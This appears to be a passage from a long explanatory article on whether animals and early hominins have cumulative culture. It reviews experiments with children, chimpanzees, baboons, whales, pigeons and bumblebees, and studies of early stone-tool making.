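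That conclusion needs a control group of children who work alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues supplied one eight years later in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020). They gave the same box to 35 children of similar age, one at a time, for at most 20 minutes. Nine reached the third stage. The box therefore can't test cumulative culture in the strict sense, because a child can find the full solution alone.

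Being in a group seems mainly to have helped the children get started. In groups, 27 of the 35 children solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of the 35 who worked alone. But among the children who solved the first stage, 56% went on to the third in both studies. Reindl and colleagues likewise suggest that groups made children keener to approach the box, but did less to help them improve on a first solution.

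In the control, a quarter of lone children solved in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees solved in 30 hours, so much of the gap between the species could come from individual problem-solving, or from familiarity with buttons and dials. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. She also thought the results showed that cumulative culture is extremely rare in other species, rather than totally absent.

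### Nuts and stones in the Nimba Mountains

Experiments with wild chimpanzees avoid some of these problems because they don't require an artificial task. *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated* (Koops, Soumah and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at Seringbara, Guinea, with a community that does not crack nuts. The researchers supplied palm nuts and stones, then in further experiments a bunch of palm fruit, nuts that were already cracked, and nuts of a different species. About 20 chimpanzees made roughly 100 visits over more than a year. None cracked a nut, although chimpanzees at Bossou, 6 kilometres away, crack nuts with stone tools. Koops and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees need to copy the know-how from others, and that nut cracking may be a product of cumulative culture.

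Critics replied that the Seringbara chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. According to a press release published by Scimex, *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*, the chimpanzees were interested in the tools at first but lost interest over several months. AFP's *Copy or innovate?* (2022) reports that the researchers thought indifference unlikely because neighbouring communities eat the nuts. But chimpanzee communities may differ in their attitudes to a food as well as in their skills. *Variation in cultural attitude, knowledge and individual motivational factors impact engagement* (2026), a field experiment with wild chimpanzees, links attitude and motivation to whether they engage with a task and use tools.

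Twenty animals is also a small sample for detecting a rare invention. If each chimpanzee independently had a one in ten chance of inventing nut cracking under these conditions, there would still be a 12% probability that none of the 20 would do it.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that chimpanzees rarely invent nut cracking, but perhaps can. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* (2020), no chimpanzee cracked nuts with tools. In an earlier experiment, a chimpanzee called Mawa did so when given the materials, apparently without a demonstration, but the experimenters assumed that Mawa had done it before because Mawa succeeded so quickly. There is also a report of nut cracking in Cameroon, 1,700 kilometres from the West African chimpanzees that crack nuts, but it is based on sounds and on tools that people might have left.

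Tennie and colleagues put nut cracking at the edge of what a chimpanzee can invent. If they are right, Mesoudi and Thornton's concept of learnability describes nut cracking better than a division between skills apes can and cannot invent. If only one chimpanzee in a thousand could invent a skill, most communities would have to wait many generations for an inventor, so in practice the skill would still depend on social learning.

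The chimpanzees in the Seringbara experiment did not invent nut cracking. They had no skilled demonstrator to watch, so the experiment could not show that chimpanzees learn it by copying.

### Learning from a trained companion

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested both halves of the question on the same animals. They worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia with large forested enclosures. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring and drop the ball into a hole in the drawer.

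For three months, each group had a working box with about 75 balls scattered around it. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts, and each group once broke off the lid to get at them, but none of them operated the drawer. The boxes stayed for another eight months without close monitoring, and keepers never found a ball inside.

The keepers then took one adult female from each group aside and taught her the sequence in about eight 20-minute sessions. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned it, four in one group and ten in the other. All of them had watched at least nine successful attempts from close by. One chimpanzee, Rachel, learned after watching nine, while another, Renate, watched 406 and never learned.

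The larger number of animals makes it less likely that chimpanzees could readily invent the skill. If one chimpanzee in ten would have found the solution in three months, the probability that all 66 would miss it was only about 0.1%. That probability rises to 26% if only one in 50 would have found it, so the experiment cannot rule out that a rare chimpanzee could invent the skill.

The 14 chimpanzees might have copied the sequence, or they might have learned only that the balls and the drawer were worth their attention and then worked out the rest. To check, van Leeuwen and colleagues split the learning into two steps. Chimpanzees who had seen more successes began handling the box sooner, which attention alone could explain. They also solved it faster once they had begun. This suggests that they learned how to solve it by watching, but attention to the right objects could speed up that step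 too, and van Leeuwen and colleagues leave the mechanism to further studies.

The before-and-after comparison is also weaker than it looks. According to the supplement to *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, in the second phase the box was fixed to the fence and experimenters kept throwing balls into the enclosure, which may have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to the balls. A third group with the same arrangement but no trained model would have shown how much this mattered.

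Only about a fifth of the animals learned the skill, but the sessions ended for practical reasons before the number of learners had levelled off. Two trained chimpanzees also led, directly or through others, to 14 more learning it, which is well above the threshold in Enquist and colleagues' model of skill survival. However, those 14 were contemporaries with a steady supply of balls and food. The model requires their young to learn the skill in turn, and this has not been tested.

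Success also depends heavily on the task. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* (2023), four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not pick up stone flaking from human demonstrations. Bumblebees have also learned from a trained demonstrator to do a task they had not invented themselves, so the ability to learn this way can't by itself bring a species close to human culture.

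### From copying to improving

At Chimfunshi, people supplied the invention and the chimpanzees copied it once. Cumulative culture also requires learners to improve on what they copy. Vale, McGuigan and colleagues (2021), in *Why do chimpanzees have diverse behavioral repertoires yet lack more complex cultures?*, gave 53 chimpanzees a tool-use task that left room for successive improvements. Chimpanzees in groups used a wider range of methods and succeeded more often than those tested alone. But their solutions were no more complex than the ones individuals invented, and the best inventions did not spread. Complex inventions were rare and came from animals with experience of similar tasks.

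One obstacle may be that chimpanzees stick with what works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* (2016), experimenters taught chimpanzees a laborious way to extract a token from a box, and a high-ranking female then demonstrated a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees who watched a skilled individual switched. After the experimenters restored the original set-up, most of these animals combined elements they had learned earlier into a better method. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), most American children aged three to five who had learned an inefficient method switched without it being made any worse.

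These results support O'Madagain and Tomasello's view that apes with an adequate technique rarely adopt a better one. But they suggest a difference of degree, because the chimpanzees changed technique when the benefit was large enough. Dean and colleagues found no sign that their chimpanzees were content with the first solution. The animals kept pushing buttons and turning dials after solving the first stage.

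Under very artificial conditions, monkeys have produced something that looks more like accumulation. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014) worked with 15 baboons that could visit touch screens whenever they liked. A baboon briefly saw a grid of 16 squares, four of them red, and got food for touching at least three of the four from memory. The computer recorded the squares it touched, mistakes included, and showed that pattern to the next baboon as its target. Each chain passed on 50 patterns this way, and the researchers analysed six chains over 12 baboon "generations".

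Performance improved steadily, with the odds of success rising by about 16% per generation, or roughly fivefold over 11 steps. On random patterns, the same baboons got slightly worse. Patterns in which all four squares touch one another became increasingly common, though they make up only 6.2% of the possibilities. Different chains also developed different sets of shapes.

The baboons had not become more skilful, though. Their mistakes had gradually replaced hard patterns with easier ones, which survived because later baboons reproduced them accurately. The baboons couldn't see one another's screens, so the computer passed every pattern from one to the next without error. The experiment shows that repeated transmission can create order without any special mental ability in the learners, but not that baboons could keep such a process going without the computer.

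Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes are a looser case. Schofield and colleagues traced changes in the habit over several decades and concluded that the macaques have cumulative culture "at least in a simple form", as *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* (2026) recounts. The most efficient technique is to dig a separate pool for rinsing. Reindl and colleagues point out that a single macaque might be able to invent this from scratch. If so, the habit meets the core criteria for cumulative culture but not the strict definition.

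### Toolsets and migrating females

Laboratory tasks last months at most, but improvements in the wild might take centuries. In the Congo region, chimpanzees use a stout stick to dig down to an underground termite nest. They then pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, and use it to fish out the termites. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that chimpanzees added local techniques like these to simpler, more widespread ones. But sticks rot, so he had to infer that history from present-day behaviour.

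In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) used genetic data to investigate how chimpanzee skills may have spread. Female chimpanzees usually move to a new community when they mature, and they could have carried skills with them. Genetic similarity between populations reveals this past migration. The researchers compared 35 study sites and sorted foraging behaviours into those that need no tool, a simple tool or a set of tools.

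Gunasekaram and colleagues found that chimpanzee toolsets had the strongest links to past migration. If apes reinvented their techniques easily, skills should appear wherever the food does, regardless of migration. Genetic evidence also pointed to old connections between sites that had a toolset and sites that had only a simpler version of it. In the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, Andrea Migliano, one of the researchers, describes this as cumulative culture "at an early stage of development".

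The evidence is indirect, and geography complicates it. *Recent genetic connectivity and clinal variation in chimpanzees* (2021) found that distance explains most of the genetic structure across the chimpanzee's range, so closely related populations also tend to be neighbours. Neighbouring forests may contain the same deep termite nests, which would encourage the same inventions. Shared habitat less naturally explains why the link is strongest for the most complex techniques, unless the foods that require toolsets are more regional than others. Even if females did carry skills between groups, we can't determine from genetic data whether the residents copied the know-how or only learned from the newcomer where to dig.

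Recent fieldwork shows that young apes have ample opportunity to learn by watching. Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, followed 28 wild chimpanzees in Uganda for about 1,100 hours and recorded when one stared closely at another's activity. Staring at food processing peaked at around five years of age and was more frequent for foods that were rare or took more steps to prepare. Permana, Permana and colleagues (2025), in *Observational social learning of “know-how” and “know-what” in wild orangutans*, argue that wild orangutans learn how to build nests by observation. Chimpanzees in Senegal also let others have their tools and fruit, and *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (2026) argues that this helps skills to spread. Slania and colleagues did not test whether the young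 could have learned the skills they recorded without watching, so Tennie's explanation could still account for those skills.

### Which parts of the capacity do apes have?

| Component | What apes have shown | What is still undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Many simple tool techniques, but complex ones only rarely | Inventions that regularly build on what others taught or showed them |
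| Learning where to act, and on what | Common enough that Tennie and colleagues accept it | How much of ape skill it accounts for |
| Learning an uninvented skill | About a fifth of the Chimfunshi chimpanzees, after at least nine observations | That they copied the technique itself, and that their young would learn it too |
| Helping others learn | Tolerance of close watching, and some transfers of tools and food | Instruction of the kind that children gave in Dean and colleagues' groups |
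| Switching to a better method | Rare while the old method works, common once it becomes much worse | Routine switching for a modest benefit |
| Repeated improvement | Indirect evidence from wild toolsets | A recorded series of improvements that ends beyond the reach of one inventor |

The Chimfunshi result makes it harder to argue that the ability to copy know-how had to evolve from nothing in hominins. Edwin van Leeuwen suspects the main causes of the difference between human and chimpanzee culture lie elsewhere, but he warns in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate themselves* that his is only one study.

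Chimpanzees invent things independently, and some of their traditions last for a very long time. But in the equation for the growth of a stock of traits, their value of *d*, the number of new traits that each existing trait gives rise to, seems close to zero. If so, better copying alone would have given the earliest hominins longer-lasting traditions without starting a take-off. For that, they would also have needed to modify what they copied and to give up a method that worked for one that worked better. Chimpanzees occasionally do both, which fits a gradual rise in capacity, with or without a threshold, more easily than the sudden appearance of a new ability. Teaching through language is the clearest exception, since no ape has shown anything close to it.

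Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest instead that groups in the genus *Homo* began to exchange members more freely, until people came to depend irreversibly on skills from other groups. If so, the threshold was a change in how populations were connected, and individual hominins need not have been much better learners than chimpanzees at the time.

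## Do whales, birds and insects build on what they inherit?

Pigeons can shorten a route home by flying it with a series of new partners, and bumblebees can learn from a companion a task that none of them worked out alone. So some parts of cumulative culture don't need anything like a human mind. But in every animal case so far, the improvement reaches a limit, starts again, or consists of a single step.

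Whales, birds and insects are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are. The last common ancestor of humans and pigeons lived more than 300 million years ago, so any capacity for cumulative culture in these species probably evolved separately and tells us little about what early hominins inherited. Studying it does help show what cumulative culture requires, including whether it requires a large brain.

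### Songs that cross an ocean

Male humpback whales sing long, nested songs. Several sounds make a phrase, a repeated phrase makes a theme, and a handful of themes in a fixed order make the song. The males in a population all sing much the same song at any one time. The song changes a little every year, and they adopt the changes.

Humpback whales in the South Pacific sometimes replace their song completely with one from another population. According to *Global cultural evolutionary model of humpback whale song*, researchers first recorded this in 1996 and 1997, when a few whales off Australia's east coast sang a song from the west coast. Within two years the old east coast song had gone. Garland, Goldizen and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic horizontal cultural transmission of humpback whale song*, tracked songs for 11 years and found that one type after another spread eastward. According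 to the University of Queensland's *Humpback whales spread songs across the Pacific* (2011), they identified 11 song types in six populations, and a song usually took about two years to spread from eastern Australia to French Polynesia. Schulze, Denkinger and colleagues (2022), in *Humpback whale song revolutions continue to spread*, have since followed these replacements into the eastern South Pacific.

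Genes can't explain a change this fast, since the same adult males drop one song and take up another.

Humpback songs also become more elaborate between replacements. *Cultural revolutions reduce complexity in the songs of humpback whales* (Allen, Garland and colleagues) analysed 412 renditions by 95 singers off eastern Australia between 2002 and 2014. As a song changed gradually, it generally became longer and gained themes and new kinds of sound. Whenever a new song took over, it was simpler than the old one. *When does cultural evolution become cumulative culture?* (Garland, Garrigue and Noad, 2022) found a similar cycle in New Caledonia. In 2003 the average song lasted about ten minutes, with 30 kinds of sound and nine themes. The song that replaced it in 2004 lasted less than four and a half minutes, with 11 kinds of sound and four themes.

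Allen and colleagues think whales may be able to learn only so much new material at once, which would limit how complex their songs can be. But they also suggest that males may prefer a new song to a complicated one. A later study, *Song complexity is maintained during inter-population cultural transmission of humpback whale songs*, makes the learning limit less likely. If a song stays as complex when it spreads to a new population, the whales there were evidently able to learn it.

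Greater complexity isn't necessarily improvement, either. Garland and colleagues compare the songs to fashion, in which simple clothes can replace elaborate ones without being worse. They tested the New Caledonian songs against Mesoudi and Thornton's four core criteria for cumulative culture and concluded that the songs met three: males introduce changes, other males learn them, and the cycle repeats. The remaining criterion is improvement. Whether the songs get better depends on whether females prefer the newer ones, and nobody has yet linked a male's song to the number of calves he fathers. Buskell and Tennie's definition does not require improvement, so the songs could count as cumulative culture under it.

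Humpback feeding is easier to judge, because a feeding technique has an obvious purpose. In 2013 Jenny Allen and colleagues described how "lobtail feeding" spread in the Gulf of Maine. Humpbacks there blow bubbles around small fish to trap them. In 1980 observers saw a whale slap the water with its tail before blowing the bubbles, and over the next 27 years more than a third of the population began to do the same. Whales that spent time with lobtail feeders were more likely to learn it. The slap is one addition to an older technique, but cumulative culture requires a series of additions.

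### A statistical pattern shared with language

Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, reported a resemblance between humpback song and human speech. In every human language researchers have checked, a few words are very common and most are rare. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, which means the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the first, the third roughly a third as often, and so on.

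To look for the pattern in whales, the researchers first had to decide where one part of a song ends and the next begins. They explain in an EarthSky article that they borrowed a method from research on how infants find words in speech. Each sound in a word makes the next fairly predictable, until the word ends and almost anything can follow. The researchers cut eight years of recordings from New Caledonia where the next sound was hardest to predict, and the resulting pieces followed Zipf's law.

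Ellen Garland, one of the researchers, says in the Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* that whale song has no meaning, so it isn't a language, and that it may be more like music. Nobody knows whether the whales notice these pieces. The result suggests that a sequence can gain this structure by being learned and passed on, much as the baboons' patterns became more orderly along each chain. The result isn't evidence of accumulation, because a song could follow Zipf's law without improving on the one before.

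### What captive whales and dolphins can copy

All of this evidence comes from watching and recording wild whales, and Garland and colleagues consider controlled learning experiments on humpbacks unfeasible at present. The controlled experiments on cetaceans test imitation in trained captive dolphins, killer whales and belugas.

*A taxonomy for vocal learning* rates one set of experiments with bottlenose dolphins as the best evidence of complex vocal learning in cetaceans. The dolphins copied computer-generated tones that rose and fell in patterns the animals had not produced before. Checking earlier sounds is important because a captive beluga that seems to imitate speech may only be making the nearest call it already has. The first paper on wild beluga calls compared some of the calls to a crowd of children shouting in the distance.

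In 2018 José Abramson and colleagues reported that a killer whale trained to copy on command could reproduce unfamiliar killer whale sounds and a few human words. Killer whales can also copy movements. *Imitation of Novel Intransitive Body Actions in a Beluga Whale (Delphinapterus leucas)* describes experiments in which killer whales repeated a familiar action up to 150 seconds after seeing it, even when they had watched and performed other actions in between.

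These animals seem to copy the form of an action, which Tennie and colleagues doubt apes do. Yet killer whales have no technology that builds up over generations. They also have no hands, so the comparison isn't a fair test of what copying alone can achieve. It does fit the models, in which good retention without new additions doesn't produce cumulative culture.

None of these experiments tested accumulation. A typical one tests whether an animal can copy what a demonstrator has just done. Testing accumulation requires a chain of learners, like the one used with baboons, and a task that leaves room for improvement. Few captive whales are available, and waiting for real generations would take decades. Because whales live so long, the strict definition is also as hard to apply to them as to people.

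### Pigeons that take a shorter way home

Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, avoided the long wait by replacing birds. They released a homing pigeon 12 times from a site 8.6 kilometres from its loft, and it settled on its own route. They then flew it 12 more times with a pigeon that didn't know the site. Next they replaced the first bird with another newcomer, and continued this way for five "generations" in each of ten chains. For comparison, ten single birds and ten fixed pairs made 60 flights each.

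The single birds and fixed pairs stopped improving after about 13 flights. In the chains, each newcomer made the route worse at first, but the new pair usually ended up with a better route than the previous pair. The chains' routes were 1.2 kilometres shorter at the end of the fifth generation than at the end of the first. Over the same number of flights, single birds shortened their routes by 50 metres and fixed pairs lengthened theirs by 40. Routes remained more alike within a chain than between chains for up to three generations, so the birds were passing on information about the route.

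Only eight chains and six fixed pairs remained by the end, because some pigeons never came home and Sasaki and Biro excluded pairs that kept flying apart. The difference in the rate of improvement between chains and fixed pairs only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047).

Newcomers may help because they know so little. An experienced pigeon repeats its route, including its detours. A newcomer has no such habit but knows roughly where home is, so it may pull the pair towards the straight line. Both birds learn the compromise, and the next newcomer pulls again. Simulations support this kind of simple explanation. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, the gains appeared without sophisticated communication or thought. Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026), in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, searched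 for the least demanding mechanism that would reproduce the experimental results, and they also attribute the gains to cognitive simplicity.

If that is how it works, every newcomer contributes the same thing, a fresh sense of direction, and improvement must stop once the route is straight. Sasaki and Biro acknowledge that the task had a fixed end point and that the routes became more efficient but not more complex. A single pigeon could in principle fly straight home, so the experiment doesn't meet the strict definition of cumulative culture.

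Something similar seems to happen in the wild. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* notes that cranes and hoofed mammals released into new areas had largely lost their migration routes. They regained the routes over generations, and the routes became straighter and better suited to the land. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites a bighorn sheep population, established for more than 200 years, that migrated twice as efficiently as one established for no more than 35 years.

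### A task no bee solved alone

In the pigeon experiment, the birds improved something that one bird could have done alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) tested the other half of the strict definition in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To reach the sugar water in their puzzle box, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab that turned the lid.

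Two colonies had closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony had them for 24 days, but no bee opened one. Bumblebees can solve simpler boxes without a demonstrator. When Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, used a box with only one step, 13 bees in two colonies learned to open it on their own.

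Even with training, the demonstrators learned to push the blue tab only after the researchers put a temporary reward under it. They then foraged alongside untrained bees, one at a time, for 30 to 40 sessions. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

Bees have a big advantage over apes in this kind of research because their lives are short. An earlier study found that bumblebees forage for about eight days on average, and 22 at most, so the longest test lasted longer than a bee's foraging life. Bridges and colleagues still can't rule out that one bee in a million would find the solution.

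It's less clear that the bees learned two steps. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one movement. All five successful observers had a squeezing demonstrator, and none of the five bees whose demonstrator used the first technique learned. Observers often followed so closely that they made the same movement, and Bridges and colleagues accept that observers could learn this way without imitating. The squeezing bees may have turned a two-step problem into an easier one-step one. But if technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall among the ten squeezing pairs about 8% of the time, so this explanation isn't certain either.

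One bee learned a skill from a demonstrator and then demonstrated it to a second bee, which demonstrated it to a third, and all three learned. The chain resembled a short tradition, but the researchers gave the first two learners the full training before letting them demonstrate. In the wild, the skill would soon disappear because bumblebee colonies in temperate regions last only a year, and the young queens that survive may have little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

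### Is human culture different because it never has to stop?

The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that other animals' cultures also accumulate, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that they compared animal and human culture with other kinds of inheritance, such as epigenetic changes, which alter how genes work without altering the genes themselves. These changes can also accumulate in animals, but they eventually stop, while human culture can keep accumulating. Morgan suggests that people can hold long sequences of instructions in mind, with goals inside goals. Making breakfast, for instance, involves fetching the pots, measuring the ingredients and cooking them, and each of these has its own steps.

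*The transition from animal to human culture*, however, maintains that animal traditions generally neither improve nor become more complex. Morgan's example of leafcutter ants is also weak. A young queen takes some of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and the fungus has changed genetically over millions of years, but those changes don't require the ants to learn anything. The pigeons and the sheep are better evidence of accumulation.

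They also fit the claim about limits, since a route can't become shorter than a straight line. Whale song fits less well, because it loses its complexity each time one song replaces another, and nobody knows whether it would otherwise have reached a limit. It is also a problem for Morgan's explanation, because humpbacks learn long sequences with several levels of nesting and still have nothing like human culture. A possible answer is that each step in making breakfast has its own goal, while a phrase in a song doesn't. If so, nesting matters only when it helps to solve problems.

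Open-endedness comes in degrees in both of the senses that Eli Elster, an anthropologist, distinguishes in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. The first is breadth. Animal culture mostly concerns food and mating, while human culture extends to clothes, table manners and storytelling. A species could have culture in any number of such areas. The second sense is close to Derex's Type II accumulation. Elster's example is the handle, which turns a nut-cracking stone into a hammer and then works for axes and brushes too. A culture could make few or many such innovations.

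If open-endedness literally means that a culture never has to stop accumulating, then a culture either has it or doesn't, but no finite record can prove that it does. Human culture might have a limit that nobody has reached. Elster says researchers haven't yet worked out how to measure open-endedness.

As in the threshold models, a yes-or-no difference in outcome could still come from a gradual change in ability, such as planning one more step or reusing an idea in one more setting. Borg and colleagues think open-endedness probably emerged this way, as hominins gradually built up, elaborated and recombined traditions. They say this could have happened at any time from a few million years ago, with the stone tools of early *Homo*, to the last few hundred thousand years, with *Homo sapiens*.

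## Did the first stone tools depend on copying?

The first stone tools may not have depended on copying. People who had never seen anyone flake stone have worked out how to do it in under an hour, so a simple flake doesn't show that its maker learned the technique from someone else. Early hominins may still have copied the technique, and neither experiments nor excavations have ruled that out.

### What a maker had to do

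To get a sharp flake, a maker has to hit a suitable stone hard and close to an edge, usually one where two faces meet at less than a right angle. A crack then spreads through the stone and frees a thin piece with a sharp rim. This break, called conchoidal fracture, leaves a characteristic bulge near the point of impact.

Sonia Harmand and colleagues (2015) inferred that the toolmakers at Lomekwi 3, a 3.3-million-year-old site in Kenya, used two main methods. In the passive hammer technique, the maker swings the core against a large fixed stone. In the bipolar technique, the maker rests the core on a stone and strikes it from above, much as a chimpanzee cracks a nut. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Lomekwi cores as extraordinarily large, heavily battered and flaked on only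 a few surfaces. Archaeologists still debate whether the tools belong to the layer used to date them.

Oldowan makers mostly worked freehand, holding the core in one hand and the hammerstone in the other. This requires better aim, and the maker also has to keep the core at the right angle to the blow. Every flake changes the shape of the core, so a careless maker soon runs out of usable edges.

Some Oldowan makers were very good at controlled flaking. At Lokalalei 2C in Kenya, archaeologists fitted flakes back onto their cores, which revealed the order of the blows. Hélène Roche and colleagues reported in 1999 that makers had struck as many as 30 flakes from a single core. To do so, the makers had to keep the flaking surface fairly flat and the edge angle workable, so that each flake left the core ready for the next. According to Key, this controlled flaking dates to at least 2.27 million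 years ago, about a million years after Lomekwi 3.

### Copied or reinvented?

If young hominins learned these movements by copying skilled makers, the Oldowan was a tradition of know-how handed down for more than a million years. But each maker may instead have worked out the technique independently. In *Early Stone Tools and Cultural Transmission* (2017), Tennie and three colleagues proposed this as the null hypothesis, the explanation archaeologists should keep until evidence rules it out. Their proposal extends to early hominins the idea that ape traditions consist of behaviours each animal can invent for itself.

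Hominins who reinvented knapping (flaking stone) could still have learned from others. A child who grew up among toolmakers would have known where the carcasses were and which stones were good, and would have had sharp flakes to play with. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) call this a "minimal culture" in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*. The flakes could look the same whether or not the makers copied the technique itself.

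### Alone with a block of glass

Snyder and colleagues tested whether people need to copy others to make stone tools by giving 28 adults in Germany a problem that a sharp flake would solve. Each volunteer had a separate four-hour session with a puzzle box, a glass hemisphere 10 centimetres across, a river cobble and a block of granite. A rope held the box shut, and the volunteer could see a reward inside. The experimenters never mentioned cutting, and they waited until after the session to ask what volunteers knew about stone tools, so that the questions couldn't give them the idea.

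Three volunteers had seen or tried flaking before. All of the other 25 used at least one flaking technique, and 22 of them made a sharp piece and cut the rope with it without any hint. On average, volunteers made about a dozen attempts to open the box in other ways, such as pounding or untwisting the rope, before they first tried anything that could have produced a flake. The first usable edge came after 36 minutes on average.

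Most of the 25 had seen a stone tool, which is a useful clue even for someone who has never watched one being made. Only two had never heard of stone tools, and both made their first cutting tool in less than 24 minutes. Even one person inventing a technique alone is enough to show that copying isn't necessary.

The experiment by Snyder and colleagues shows this only for modern humans. The volunteers had grown up with knives and presumably knew that broken glass cuts. The researchers also chose glass in a shape that was easy to flake. An early hominin with a brain less than half the size of ours faced a harder problem in flaking a lump of lava.

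The result also fits Lomekwi 3 better than it fits skilled Oldowan work. Nearly four-fifths of the volunteers' successful flaking used the bipolar or passive hammer technique, which Harmand and colleagues inferred at Lomekwi. Only about a fifth was freehand, although 20 of the 25 inexperienced volunteers tried freehand flaking. The angles on their flakes fell within the Oldowan range, but the volunteers tended to strike closer to the edge than Oldowan makers did. Nobody has tested whether people can reach the standard of Lokalalei 2C on their own, but Snyder and colleagues suspect that they could with enough practice.

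### What teaching adds

Earlier experiments seemed to support copying because people flaked better when someone helped them. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, passed flaking skills along chains of volunteers, 184 adults in all. They compared five ways of learning:

- examining finished flakes
- watching someone make them
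- basic teaching, without gestures or speech
- teaching with gestures
- teaching with speech

Teaching improved performance, especially when the teacher could talk. Simply watching brought no clear improvement over examining the flakes.

How much speech helps people learn to make stone tools depends on what it is compared with. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people taught by speech alone did worse than those taught by gesture alone or by both together. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared words, gestures and imitation by asking 30 beginners to replicate an expert's actions.

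Snyder and colleagues point out that experiments like these measure how much faster people learn with help, but don't test whether they could learn without it. Even the volunteers who got the least help in the experiment by Morgan and colleagues had finished flakes to study.

Faster learning could still have mattered in evolution. If a young hominin needed months to discover what an adult could teach in a week, natural selection might have favoured teaching long before any tool required it. Morgan and colleagues argue that dependence on stone tools favoured teaching and language in this way. Their results are compatible with a gradual rise in the capacity for culture, in which copying first made learning quicker and only later became necessary.

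### Apes that don't make the connection

Apes do much worse than people at this kind of task. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) gave 11 chimpanzees hammers, prepared stone cores and boxes of food that required cutting. None made a flake, and none used the flakes the experimenters supplied. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, human demonstrations didn't help the four Chimfunshi chimpanzees either.

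The apes that have learned to make and use stone flakes had unusually close contact with people. Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers had trained to communicate with symbols, cut open a box with a human-made flake on the first day of testing. He later learned to make his own flakes, partly by hurling stones at a hard floor, a technique nobody had shown him. An orangutan called Abang learned both skills after repeated demonstrations, and at one point his keeper guided his hand as he cut.

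In *Experimental investigation of orangutans' lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours*, Motes-Rodrigo, McPherron and colleagues (2022) tested five orangutans without this background. Two had the materials but saw no demonstration, and at first neither made a flake. When the researchers left a human-made flake on the floor, a young male called Loui picked it up in his mouth and used it to pierce the cover of a box. In a later test, in which he could trade flakes for grapes, Loui pulled the core off its mount and bashed it on the floor. Three sharp pieces came off, the heaviest weighing less than 2 grams, and he ignored them. The other three each saw at least 27 demonstrations, which didn't help much.

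Loui could use and produce a sharp stone, but never made one in order to use it. Hominins may have had to connect the two. That's a step in individual problem-solving, and a hominin could have taken it without getting any better at copying.

The negative results are weaker evidence than they seem. For safety, the researchers fixed the orangutans' cores in place and chained their hammers, and Loui made flakes only after he got the core loose. As with nut cracking at Seringbara, the sample of chimpanzees is too small to rule out an occasional inventor. Bandini and colleagues also mention an earlier report that untrained captive capuchin monkeys made and used flakes without a demonstration. Capuchins are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, so the chimpanzees' failure may not be evidence of what our common ancestor with them could do.

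### Flakes made by accident

Wild monkeys often make sharp flakes by accident. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, found that when yellow-breasted capuchins in Brazil crack nuts, they leave flakes like those of early hominins. Bearded capuchins break stones by pounding them together, perhaps to eat powdered lichen or quartz, according to *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*. Long-tailed macaques also make flakes by accident. Chimpanzees sometimes chip their stones when they miss a nut, but *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* notes that they don't cut with the fragments, perhaps because their teeth are sharp enough.

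These accidents suggest an easy route to the first tools. Hominins who pounded nuts or bones would have left sharp stone fragments, and natural processes also break stone into sharp pieces. An individual could have picked one up and cut with it long before anyone struck a stone on purpose, so hominins need not have invented the hammer blow, the flake and cutting all at once.

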